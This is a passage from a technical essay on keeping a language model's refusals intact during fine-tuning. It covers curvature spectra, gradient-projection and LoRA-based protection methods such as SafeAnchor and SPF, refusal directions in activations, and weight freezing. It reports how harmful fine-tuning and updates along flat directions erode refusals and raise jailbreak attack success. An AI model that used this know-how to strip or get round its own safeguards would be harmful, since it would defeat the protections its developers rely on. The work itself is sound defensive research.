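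The tail that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model has the same property. When eigenvalues fall in inverse proportion to rank, each tenfold range of ranks contains ten times as many directions as the one before, each about a tenth as steep, so every range has about the same total curvature. If this law held to the end of the spectrum, protecting the steepest million of the 168 million directions (counting embeddings) would leave about half of the tail's curvature unprotected.

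Such a tail also has no natural cut-off. Lowering the threshold for a "steep" direction tenfold raises the number of steep directions tenfold. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, finds a similar decline for changes to a model's activations, the vectors passed between layers. So the premise that each protected behaviour occupies few directions is incomplete until a developer states how much harm is acceptable.

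### Flat for which text, and for how far?

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a dataset, so its Hessian is an average too. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a refusal, and some direction has curvature 100 for refusals and none for anything else. Its eigenvalue in the average is 0.0001, a million times smaller than an outlier eigenvalue of 100. A step of length 0.2 along it raises the average loss by 0.000002, which no developer would notice. But on refusals, the same step raises the loss by 2 per token, dividing the probability of each refusal token by about seven.

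None of the three language-model spectra would reveal such a direction, because they all come from general text. Larger samples of similar text would not help much. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and Granziol and Juarev saw little change when they used 30 times as much of Pythia-160M's training data. A different kind of text can change the spectrum considerably. For a trained model, Granziol found no outliers on random data but several on news, and their number rose as he added articles. To find the directions that are steep for refusals, a developer has to compute the Fisher matrix on prompts that call for refusal.

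Measuring each layer separately can also understate the harm. Granziol and Juarev moved the weights of Qwen-0.6B's 28 layers along a random direction, first all together and then one layer at a time, and recorded how each layer's gradient changed. The two results would agree if the layers did not interact, but they differed by 94 per cent in relative terms, and the average cosine between them was 0.31. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model under fine-tuning, the average cosine was close to zero. For a Fisher matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, changing 28 layers together can do at most 28 times the sum of the harms from changing each alone. A developer who sets a separate limit on harm for each layer should allow for that factor.

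Meterez and colleagues tested how long training can continue before a quadratic approximation, such as the Fisher formula, breaks down. At every tenth of the training run, they replaced the true loss with its quadratic approximation, continued training on that, and compared the resulting models on the true loss. From checkpoints in the first 30 per cent of training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10 per cent for at most 0.3 per cent of the training budget. From the 90 per cent checkpoint, it stayed that accurate for 8.4 to 10 per cent of the budget, and 10 per cent was the longest they tested.

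Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so the late figures are the relevant ones, and they are encouraging. Ten per cent of this budget is 300 million tokens, far more than many fine-tuning runs use. But the learning rate had fallen by then, which may have kept the weights closer to the checkpoint. The model also kept training on the same kind of text, and the test measured the average loss on that text. Fine-tuning on legal questions moves the weights in other directions, and predicting the average loss well does not guarantee predicting refusals well. Springer and colleagues also argue that curvature in the fine-tuning loss can bend an initially safe path towards the sensitive directions.

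### Does learning use the steep directions or the flat ones?

Gur-Ari and colleagues found that real updates are far from random. They trained a small network of about 90,000 weights to recognise ten digits. After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient's squared length lay in the ten-dimensional outlier subspace, compared with about 0.01 per cent for a random vector. The subspace changed little from then on, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it. They suggested that learning might take place almost entirely inside this subspace.

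If so, tasks that share outlier directions would collide, and protecting one would block the next.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the suggestion in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a network on small random batches of examples. They used three small networks: a fully connected one for digits, a convolutional one for photographs and a transformer for film reviews. They trained each normally until the part of the gradient inside the outlier subspace had reached 95 per cent of the gradient's length. They then continued training in two ways, recomputing the subspace at every step. One version kept only the part of each update inside the outlier subspace, and the other kept only the part in the bulk.

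When training was confined to the outlier subspace, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Training confined to the bulk worked as well as ordinary SGD, even though it discarded most of every update. The networks still had room to improve when these restrictions began, since the photograph classifier was only about 53 per cent accurate at that point.

To explain this, Song and colleagues compare the loss to a narrow valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. In their two-weight version, the loss is ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x, even though x contributes only 0.05 to the loss and y contributes 0.125. Random batches keep pushing the weights slightly up the walls, and the gradient mostly corrects for that. Lasting progress comes from the small component along the floor. When they switched from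 random batches to the full dataset, the gradient's alignment with the outliers disappeared almost at once.

Several later experiments support this result. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) projects the averaged steps and finds the same when several machines train separately and then average their changes. *BSFA* (2025) scales the two parts of each update separately and finds that the bulk part markedly affects the speed of learning, while the outlier part has little effect. However, in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training with the outlier part removed from the start often matched SGD but frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

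For a language model, Meterez and colleagues estimated how much of the loss that training could still remove lies along each eigenvector of the Gauss–Newton matrix, after allowing for the optimiser's rescaling of the weights. In the part of the tail they could resolve, this amount fell only as rank to the power of about −0.1 to −0.2. If an exponent of −0.15 held across the whole spectrum, the steepest tenth of the directions would contain only about 14 per cent of the removable loss.

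Some evidence points the other way. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves that in certain simple classification problems, the whole training path, not just the gradient, aligns with the outlier subspace. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training restricted to what it calls the "bulk" fails unless that subspace has around 4,000 dimensions, whereas about 300 suffice in another subspace. But this bulk is defined by how a network's final weights depend on its starting weights, so it may not match the flat directions of the Hessian.

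Song and colleagues' result suggests that a developer who tries to protect refusals by removing a few steep directions from every update need not slow new learning, even when those directions contain most of the gradient. But removing them may not protect the refusals. The photograph classifier learned through directions that are nearly flat according to the Hessian, so movement in flat directions can change what a network does. If a model learned to refuse by moving along flat directions, later training might reverse that movement without using any of the steep directions.

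These experiments removed the outlier directions of the same task the network was learning. Protecting refusals instead means removing the steep directions for refusal while training on another task, which may need those directions. We can't tell from the valley picture how often that happens.

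## How much room does each protected update use up?

The room needed to protect what a model learns in each round of fine-tuning depends on whether the protection method stores gradients or the inputs to each layer.

### Storing gradients

Orthogonal gradient descent (Farajtabar et al.) stores a gradient for each protected example, and each gradient takes up only one of the D dimensions.

Storing protected directions uses up memory long before it uses up the model's dimensions. A gradient has one entry per model weight, so at two bytes per entry, storing one direction for a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. Protecting a thousand refusals of a hundred tokens each, with one direction per token, would take 1.4 petabytes.

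The protection is also only approximate. Projection removes the first-order change in the model's output on a stored example but leaves the change due to curvature, which quadruples when the step length doubles. The protection therefore weakens as training moves the weights further from where the method computed the gradient.

Saha and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The network had about 89,000 weights and the method stored 200 gradients per task, so after ten tasks it had used only about 2 per cent of the available room. Accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by an average of 6 points with one pass over each task's data, and by 14 points with five passes. Some of this forgetting may come from images whose gradients the method never stored, but curvature would explain why it grew with longer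 training. With Saha and colleagues' own method, accuracy fell by 3 points in both cases.

### Storing a layer's inputs

Gradient Projection Memory relies on the fact that the weight gradient for a layer y = Wx is the error vector times the transposed input, δxᵀ, so plain gradient descent changes each row of W only within the span of the inputs. Optimisers that rescale each entry separately, such as Adam, can produce updates outside that span, so a method that uses them should project the final update as well as the gradient.

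Suppose x has d_in entries and y has d_out. If the method protects k input directions, it removes k dimensions from each of the d_out rows, so the fraction of the matrix's dimensions removed is

(k × d_out) / (d_in × d_out) = k/d_in.

The number of rows in a matrix doesn't affect how many protected directions it can hold. A matrix with 4,096 inputs fills up after 4,096 protected directions, whether it has a thousand rows or a million.

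If every layer of a seven-billion-parameter model had this input width, protecting one direction per layer would lock about 1.7 million weight dimensions, whereas a stored gradient locks one. But each direction takes only about 8 kilobytes per layer to store, and the protection doesn't weaken as the weights change.

### Ten directions at a time

Suppose that each protected update adds ten new directions to a layer of width 4,096. To estimate how much this slows later learning, we can borrow a result from *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. It assumes that the protected subspace has a random orientation relative to the new task's gradient. Projecting out k of r dimensions then preserves, on average, at least 1 − k/r of the gradient's squared length. The theoretical guarantee on how fast training converges weakens by a factor of

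r/(r − k).

Applying this to a growing protected set is an extrapolation. That paper's method recomputes about ten directions at every training step, so its protected set never grows. It also removes directions on the output side of each matrix, though a square matrix has the same number of directions on both sides.

In *LW2G*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) suggest another measure of the effect of protection, the angle between a gradient and what remains of it after projection. They prove that this angle grows as the protected space grows. If the protected directions are random, the square of its sine is about k/r, which gives the last column below.

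| Protected updates | Share of the width taken | Slowdown factor | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.002 | 3° |
| 100 | 24% | 1.32 | 30° |
| 200 | 49% | 1.95 | 44° |
| 300 | 73% | 3.74 | 59° |
| 400 | 98% | 43 | 81° |

The 410th update fills the layer. Most of the slowdown comes late, and the factor doesn't pass 10 until update 369. A developer who tested the method on only the first hundred updates might reasonably conclude that protection caused almost no slowdown.

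Training time could grow by more than the factor suggests. The factor applies to a bound on how much gradient remains after a given number of steps, and for training on random batches this bound falls only with the square root of the number of steps. Reaching the same bound would take 1.75 times as many steps after 100 protected updates and about 1,800 times as many after 400. These figures come from worst-case guarantees, and real training may do better.

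If a model's matrices have different sizes, the guarantee depends on the smallest row dimension. If that dimension were 1,024, the factor would reach 43 after 100 updates instead of 400.

### Why every method needs a threshold

A method can use ten directions per update only if its protection is inexact. Null-space editing corrects individual facts in a model by changing a layer's weights only in the null space of the inputs whose outputs must stay the same. Protecting 41 refusals of 100 tokens each gives 4,100 such inputs, which could span all the dimensions of a layer of width 4,096 and leave none for an edit.

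Fixing all of a model's outputs can also use up every free dimension, even in the full weight space. For each token, a language model produces a score for every word in its vocabulary. Fixing every score on a million tokens with a 100,000-word vocabulary imposes 10¹¹ constraints, more than the number of parameters in most models.

Many of the constraints in this count follow from others, because the model computes all 100,000 scores from one hidden vector. With a hidden width of 4,096, fixing that vector on a million tokens takes at most 4.1 billion constraints, and fixing the final layer that turns it into scores takes another 0.4 billion. A seven-billion-parameter model could satisfy these. But at about 1.6 million tokens, a small number for language-model training, there would be as many constraints as parameters.

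Protection methods therefore choose which directions to give up. Saha and colleagues do this with an energy threshold:

1. After training on a task, pass a few hundred or fewer of its examples through the network.
2. For each layer, collect the inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
3. Use singular value decomposition to order the input directions by how much of R's energy, meaning its total squared length, each one carries.
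4. Keep the smallest number of directions that together carry at least a share ε of the energy.
5. For later tasks, count the energy that existing protected directions already cover, and add only enough new directions to reach ε.

Their thresholds lie between 0.95 and 1. A threshold of 0.95 leaves up to 5 per cent of the inputs' squared length unprotected. An input with 5 per cent of its squared length outside the protected subspace has 22 per cent of its length there, and later updates can change how the layer responds to that part. Raising the threshold to 0.997 reduces the unprotected part to about 5 per cent of the length, but requires protecting more directions.

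The threshold also ranks directions by energy, not by their effect on the model's behavior. A low-energy direction could still affect whether the model refuses.

Null-space editing can also use a threshold, treating directions with very low energy as part of the null space. If this left a tenth of the directions in a 4,096-wide layer free, and the editor also protected each new fact with one direction, it could make about 410 edits before running out of free directions.

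### How fast the room fills in experiments

Saha and colleagues report how many directions their method used on the shuffled-digit tasks. They set the threshold at 0.95 for the first layer and 0.99 for the others.

| Layer | Input width | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 784 | 81 | 340 | 543 |
| Second | 100 | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| Third | 100 | 41 | 82 | 88 |

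The second layer was full after six tasks, so its weights couldn't change during the last four. The network still learned those tasks through its other layers. Its average accuracy over all ten was 93.9 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for a network trained on all the tasks together. A model can therefore keep learning after one layer is full, but any further learning has to happen in the other layers.

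Later tasks also added fewer new directions. The tenth task added 31 to the first layer, while the first task added 81, because earlier tasks had already covered much of the tenth task's input energy.

A larger network, trained on ten groups of photographs, showed less of this saving. Its widest layer had 2,048 inputs, and each task added between 93 and 113 directions, perhaps because Saha and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.970 to 0.997 over the ten tasks. At that rate, the layer would fill after about 20 tasks. The network's third layer had used 473 of its 512 directions after ten tasks.

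The similarity of the tasks matters too. Five different image datasets used 78 per cent of the room in one network. In a nearly identical network, twenty tasks from a single dataset used 76 per cent, even with a stricter threshold. Saha and colleagues warn that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of unlike tasks this way.

The loss in performance can be small until the room runs out. After the five datasets, average accuracy was 91.2 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent for joint training. This fits the table for the 4,096-wide layer, where most of the loss comes near the end. But in the photograph experiments each task had its own output layer, which the method left unconstrained. A language model uses one output layer for all tasks, so these results may overstate how well the method would work there.

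These measurements make ten directions per update look optimistic. If each update to a language model needed a hundred new directions, a layer of width 4,096 would be full after 41 updates. Measurements on small image classifiers don't establish which figure is closer for language models, but they show that the number of directions a single update needs can be a substantial fraction of the layer's width.

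### The dilemma of disjoint and overlapping tasks

The slowdown factor assumes that inputs are randomly oriented relative to the protected subspace, but inputs from real tasks may overlap with it far more or far less.

Let p be the share of a new input's squared length that lies inside the protected subspace, and let x⊥ be the part outside. Projection replaces the gradient δxᵀ with δx⊥ᵀ. A step of size η then changes the layer's output for x by −ηδ|x⊥|² instead of −ηδ|x|². The layer learns from this example more slowly by a factor of

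|x|²/|x⊥|² = 1/(1 − p).

For random directions, p averages k/r, which gives the earlier factor of r/(r − k). The extremes are more revealing.

If the new task's inputs are orthogonal to the protected subspace, p is zero and projection doesn't slow learning. But every direction the task uses is new, so protecting it afterwards takes up as many free dimensions as the task uses. If the inputs lie entirely inside the protected subspace, p is one. Protecting the new task then takes no extra room, but the layer can't learn from those inputs, even if thousands of other directions are free.

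With this kind of protection, a layer can learn only from the part of an input outside the protected subspace, and the method must then protect that part too. Disjoint tasks therefore use up the free dimensions, while protection blocks learning on tasks that overlap with earlier ones.

I expect overlap to be the more pressing problem for language models. Medical questions, legal questions and harmful requests differ in content, but they share grammar, common words and chat formatting. A layer that receives similar vectors for all of them would have a high p from the start. With p at 0.95, that layer would learn 20 times more slowly, even if few directions were protected.

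*Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues, 2020) gives tasks disjoint subspaces by design, assuming that the network has enough parameters for all of them. The method divides a random orthogonal basis for the m-dimensional second-to-last layer among T tasks, so each task gets m/T dimensions, rounded down. With m = 4,096, twenty tasks get 204 dimensions each, and a thousand tasks get four each. To fit twice as many tasks without shrinking their subspaces, the paper proposes doubling the layer's width.

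Dividing one layer among the tasks does not keep them apart in the others, because the gradients become less orthogonal as they pass back through earlier layers. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also constrain the weight matrices to preserve angles. The method requires a task label for each input, which would be awkward for refusals because a harmful request can arrive during any task.

Hess and colleagues point out that strict projection also prevents later training from improving earlier tasks. They describe newer methods that relax the projection, either by scaling gradients instead of removing parts of them or by loosening the constraint for the old tasks most related to the new one. These methods allow some learning inside the protected subspace, but they no longer keep the response to old inputs fixed.

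Feng and colleagues add parameters when the overlap becomes too large. They keep an image model frozen and train small sets of vectors called prompts. For each new task, they measure the angle between its gradient and the projected gradient for every existing prompt set. If all the angles exceed a threshold, they create a new set. Otherwise, they reuse the set with the smallest angle. This avoids running out of room by letting the number of parameters grow, but the model then has to pick the right prompts for each input.

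### Disjoint adapters

Methods based on LoRA involve the same choice. O-LoRA keeps each new adapter's subspace orthogonal to those of earlier adapters. A layer of width 4,096 has room for 256 adapters if each takes up 16 directions. InfLoRA instead makes the new adapter's input matrix orthogonal to directions stored as in Gradient Projection Memory.

A LoRA adapter changes a layer's output for an input x by BAx, where A and B are its two thin matrices. The change is guaranteed to be zero only if x is orthogonal to every row of A. Keeping a new adapter orthogonal to an old one doesn't guarantee this for the old task's inputs, because they may extend well beyond the directions the old adapter used.

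*Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on six tasks for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. KeepLoRA constrains A in the same way as InfLoRA. EBLoRA, the paper's own method, also keeps updates orthogonal to stored directions, but gives every direction within an update the same strength.

| Method | Average accuracy after all tasks | Average change on earlier tasks |
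|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 61.4 | −15.4 |
| O-LoRA | 64.1 | −11.1 |
| KeepLoRA | 67.9 | −7.9 |
| EBLoRA | 72.8 | −2.0 |

KeepLoRA forgot less than O-LoRA, as expected from the argument about inputs, although the two methods may differ in other ways. More surprisingly, a version of EBLoRA with equal strengths but no protected directions reached 70.2 per cent accuracy and lost only 5.1 points on earlier tasks. Adding the orthogonality constraint raised accuracy to 72.1 per cent and cut that loss to 2.6 points.

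Gu and colleagues explain that ordinary LoRA puts most of an update's strength into a few directions, which makes it more likely to disrupt earlier knowledge. Spreading the strength evenly reduces that disruption without reserving any room. In this experiment, it reduced forgetting more than the protected directions did, so some of the forgetting that projection targets may be preventable without reserving room. The experiment covered six tasks, which is too few to show what happens as the protected set fills up.

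### A protected set that stays the same size

SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues' method, protects only safe behaviour, so its protected set need not grow with every new domain. It trains rank-16 adapters on the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The adapter for each query matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable coordinates.

1. Compute the Fisher matrix of each adapter on 500 safety examples, which include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
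2. Protect the eigenvectors that account for 90 per cent of the total of its eigenvalues. On average, this takes about eight directions per layer.
3. During training on a new domain, remove the gradient's component along those directions, fully in layers where the Fisher matrix is large and partly elsewhere.
4. After each domain, compute the directions again, merge them with the old ones, and discard the weakest.
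5. If the refusal rate on a separate set of harmful requests has fallen by more than 5 per cent of its original value, briefly retrain on the safety examples.

The method also penalizes changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. Guo and colleagues measure safety by averaging a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias. The original model scored 91.4. After training on medicine, law and code in turn, plain LoRA scored 43.6 and SafeAnchor 85.2. Plain LoRA averaged 62.7 on the three domains, and SafeAnchor averaged 61.4.

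The full method masks part of the loss in domain performance, so these results support nearly lossless protection less strongly than they seem to. With strict projection alone, the safety score was 79.6 and the domain score fell to 58.3, 4.4 points below plain LoRA. Fine-tuning had raised the domain score by 24.5 points, so strict projection lost about 18 per cent of that gain.

If the protected directions were random, removing eight of 131,072 would slow learning by a factor of only 1.00006. The actual slowdown was much larger, which suggests that training on the domains would otherwise have used those particular directions. Here overlap limited learning even though well over 99.9 per cent of the adapter's coordinates were still free.

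Protecting slightly more directions had a similar effect. When Guo and colleagues raised the share of the Fisher total from 90 to 95 per cent in the full method, safety rose by 0.7 points and the domain score fell by 1.6.

The merging step keeps the count near eight because the old and new directions are similar. Guo and colleagues report average cosines of 0.87 to 0.91 between successive sets. Suppose each of eight old directions pairs with a new one at a cosine of 0.9. Combining each pair gives one direction with a weight of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and another with a weight of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The eight directions of weight 1.9 account for 95 per cent of the total weight of 16, so the method can keep those eight and discard the rest.

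Discarding directions saves room, but it also removes protection from anything the old set covered that the merged set does not. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In a longer run with five domains, the number of directions did not appear to grow, but the safety score fell by about two points per domain, to 81.6. Guo and colleagues do not separate the effect of discarded directions from other causes. If the decline continued at the same rate, SafeAnchor would reach plain LoRA's three-domain score of 43.6 after about 24 domains.

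Guo and colleagues also warn that longer sequences could exhaust the free directions, though they saw no sign of this in five domains. The risk would be greater for a developer who also wanted to protect the medical, legal and coding skills. Two unrelated sets of eight directions have no similar pairs to merge, so all 16 directions have a weight of 1 and the method must keep 15 of them to reach 90 per cent. The protected set would therefore grow with almost every skill added.

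## Is safe behaviour carried by only a few directions?

SafeAnchor protects about eight directions per layer, which makes sense only if refusals depend on very few directions. Some researchers count these directions in the weights, which training changes, and others count them in the activations, which the model computes for each input. Finding few directions in the activations does not guarantee that there are few in the weights.

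### The gradients of refusals

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* provides the main evidence from weights by comparing a safety gradient with gradients from other tasks. It covers three chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion weights. The safety gradient comes from harmful requests paired with refusals, and the others come from school maths problems and code, specifically database queries.

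The paper orders each gradient's directions by singular value decomposition, as Gradient Projection Memory does for a layer's inputs. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on down to σᵣ, the share of the energy in the strongest k directions is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²).

The Llama model has these shares:

| Directions kept | Refusals | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
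| 20 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The top ten directions account for 0.88 of the energy for refusals in Mistral and 0.90 in Qwen, but only 0.32 to 0.48 for maths and code.

The number of directions needed also depends on the threshold. In the Llama model, ten directions leave out 15 per cent of the gradient's energy, or squared length, so the part left out is 39 per cent as long as the full gradient. Raising the share of energy captured from 96 to 98 per cent takes 900 more directions, which is more than a fifth of those in a layer of width 4,096.

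The same paper builds a defence on this result, called safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the new task's gradient on a batch of 64 examples, and the safety gradient on one refusal.
2. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, apply the task gradient unchanged.
3. If it is negative, the step would make refusals less likely. In each weight matrix, remove the task gradient's components along the ten or so strongest output directions of the safety gradient.

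SPF can use a single refusal because different refusals have similar gradients. To measure the similarity, the paper compares the directions from one refusal, A, with those from a batch, B:

φ = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(rank A, rank B).

The score is 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one, and it was above 0.8 in the Llama model. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces in a layer of width 4,096 would score about 0.002. A high score means less if the batch's subspace is large, since a random subspace would score about 0.5 against one with 2,000 dimensions. The paper describes a comparison of principal directions, which suggests that both subspaces were small.

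A behavioural test supports the same conclusion. Replacing the single refusal with an average over 64 varied ones gave nearly the same level of safety, as long as the single refusal was generic. A refusal about a specific harm, such as cracking a WiFi password, protected well against requests in its own category but not always against others. Some directions therefore seem to matter only for particular kinds of request.

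Before fine-tuning, the Llama model answered 1.5 per cent of harmful requests, according to a classifier. This share is called attack success.

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, SPF | Task score, ordinary | Task score, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95.5% | 1.9% | – | – |
| Maths | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Code | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |

Ordinary training raised the maths score by 8.2 points, so SPF lost only about 2 per cent of the gain. In Mistral and Qwen, there was no measurable loss on maths.

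However, SPF can increase refusals as well as preserve them, because it allows every training step that makes refusals more likely. After maths training with SPF, Mistral's attack success rate was 1.8 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent before any fine-tuning. Attack success rate does not measure whether the model also refuses more harmless requests.

The count of ten directions also covers only a single training step. Five passes through the maths data take almost 600 steps, so the total could be much larger than ten if the directions change during training. The run on harmful answers is a weaker test of this, because five passes through 100 examples take only about ten steps.

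### How length and sameness lower the rank

A refusal may have a low-rank gradient because it is short. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rank of a weight matrix's gradient cannot exceed the number of tokens used to compute it. Each token contributes the outer product of an error vector and an input vector, which is a rank-1 matrix, and the sum of n such matrices has rank at most n. *DAGER* (2024) applies the same limit to attention layers.

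SPF's single refusal has about 20 tokens of text, plus chat-format markers. If it had only those 20 tokens, the top 20 directions would hold all the energy of its gradient. The same would be true of any other 20-token answer, whether or not it concerned safety.

This limit makes another of the paper's experiments harder to interpret. In that experiment, protecting 100 or more directions noticeably reduced maths accuracy, but one short refusal may not have 100 directions to protect. The paper mentions accumulating safety gradients, which could provide more. If the experiment didn't do this, many of the extra directions were arbitrary, and the accuracy lost by protecting them is not evidence about refusals.

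The token limit cannot fully explain the table of gradient spectra, though. In the Llama model, 2 per cent of the refusal energy lies outside the top 1,000 directions, so the rank must be above 1,000. That requires more than 1,000 tokens, or over 50 refusals of 20 tokens each. (This assumes that the shares describe individual weight matrices, as the paper's layer-by-layer plots suggest.)

Length may still contribute to the gap, because more tokens can spread the energy over more directions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measures this for the gradient with respect to a model's output scores, rather than its weights. Fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70 per cent of that gradient. The number needed to capture 99.9 per cent grew with the batch, to up to 30,000 for a batch of 500,000 tokens. A worked maths solution is much longer than a refusal, so maths gradients may need more directions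 for this reason alone. Length is a less convincing explanation for code, since a database query is often about as short as a refusal, although the question before it may be longer.

Sameness could have a larger effect. Suppose a batch contains N answers, and a share c of the squared length of each token's contribution is common to the tokens in the same position in every answer. The rest is unrelated from one answer to the next. Adding the N answers multiplies the squared length of the common part by N², but multiplies that of the unrelated parts by only N. The common part then holds a share of

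Nc / (Nc + 1 − c)

of the total energy. With 64 answers and c = 0.1, this is 0.88. With c = 0.01, it is 0.39. If the common part spans ten directions, these figures are close to the measured top-ten shares for refusals and for maths. So the gap could arise if refusals share a tenth of their content and maths solutions share a hundredth. The result also depends on the size of the batch. With 640 answers, the maths figure would rise to 0.87, about the same as for refusals with 64.

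Refusals are very alike. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 256 harmful requests from 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write all the refusals. They also tried three public safety datasets and answers from four other models.

The model's confidence also affects how much each token contributes. Katz and colleagues give the error for a correct token as p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. A token with a probability of 0.1 has an error of −0.9, and one with a probability of 0.99 has an error of −0.01, so the less likely token contributes about 8,100 times as much squared error. If a model gives two of a refusal's 20 tokens a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.99, the two less likely tokens account for 99.9 per cent of the total squared error.

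A safety-trained model already predicts most of a typical refusal well, so the few words it predicts poorly may dominate its gradient. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model answered only 1.5 per cent of harmful requests but scored only 26 per cent on the code task. Low rank might therefore partly reflect how well the model already performs the behaviour.

A fair comparison would match the answers for length, variety and predictability. Researchers could also compare long refusals that explain their reasons in different ways with one-line maths answers in a fixed format. If refusals still had the lower rank, the difference would more likely come from safety than from wording.

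### What an averaged gradient leaves out

Even if the rank still looked low after that comparison, it would not measure how many directions of change damage refusals. A gradient averaged over many refusals is a single direction in weight space, whatever the rank of its matrices.

Averaging can also hide directions that individual refusals depend on. Suppose one refusal has the gradient g + h and another has g − h. Their average is g, so a method that protects only the averaged gradient leaves h free. But a step along h makes one of the refusals less likely. h would appear in the Fisher matrix, because the matrix is computed by squaring each example's gradient before averaging.

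Experiments on restoring refusals leave the same gap. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights on 100 harmful answers, which raised attack success from 1.5 to 95.5 per cent. They then trained it on one refusal for ten passes, and attack success fell to zero. The same repair cut the rate from 98.5 to 16.4 per cent in Mistral and from 98.8 to 10.0 per cent in Qwen, both below the rates before fine-tuning. Repairing models trained on useful tasks barely changed their task scores.

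SPF and this repair method each need only one example. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests another method that removes conflicting gradients, using 10 to 200 safety examples. The harmfulness score (lower is safer) fell from 4.6 with ten examples to 3.5 with twenty.

One refusal about system security cannot teach a model which requests involve fraud or malware, so the harmful training probably left the model's ability to recognise such requests intact and changed only how it responded to them. Correcting the response may take very few directions. Protecting the ability to recognise harmful requests could take many more, and a single example might not repair that ability if training damaged it.

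### One activation direction or several

The best-known claim that refusal is simple comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who tied it to a single direction in a model's activations. Later work has found several such directions.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for cones of refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every direction made by adding non-negative amounts of a few perpendicular basis directions. Adding any direction in the cone had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. They can't rule out further refusal directions outside these cones.

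They also found that removing one direction from the activations weakened a perpendicular direction in later layers. This is a problem for any argument that treats orthogonality as independence, because later layers can mix what an earlier layer kept apart. A stricter search still found several directions that barely influenced one another. In the smallest Gemma model, removing more of these together weakened refusals further, so the directions seem to contribute separately.

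Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how activations change when a model learns to refuse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and on harmless requests. The model's refusal accuracy rose to 90 per cent. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, and counted how many directions were needed to explain a chosen share of the change. With supervised training, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number needed peaked around the 20th layer and fell back to one at the last layer.

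The strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Weaker ones responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a role-playing instruction. When Pan and colleagues removed the sixth-strongest direction in layer 14, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused the others. A developer who kept only the top five directions in that layer would have left it out. This low-energy direction therefore mattered for safety, although it is in the activations and SPF chooses its directions from weight gradients.

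Pan and colleagues count only what safety training changed. If the model could already recognise toxic content, their count would leave out that ability, even though refusals depend on it.

Five or even twenty directions are very few in a layer with thousands. If only activation directions mattered, having several refusal directions instead of one would hardly weaken the argument that protecting safe behaviour leaves nearly all dimensions available for updates.

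### From activations to weights

Suppose that refusal depends on the activation along one direction, r, and that a weight matrix W contributes rᵀWx to it. To keep this contribution the same for every input x, each later update ΔW must satisfy

rᵀΔW = 0.

This removes one dimension for each input coordinate, or 4,096 of the 16.8 million dimensions in a square matrix of width 4,096. Five such directions would remove 20,480 dimensions, or 0.12 per cent of the total.

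As with null-space protection, the constraint does not protect x, which the earlier layers produce. Those layers have to detect that a request is harmful and pass that information on. Training can change them, and so change rᵀWx, without violating the constraint. A single refusal direction in the activations may therefore depend on weights throughout the earlier layers.

Freezing experiments test the weights directly. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that a small share of a model's weights is unusually important for safety. But in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and found that protecting the most important weights may not be enough. They measured attack success on plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, counting an answer as a refusal if it began with a typical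 refusal phrase.

| Safety-relevant weights frozen | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10% | 34.0% |
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 18.4% |
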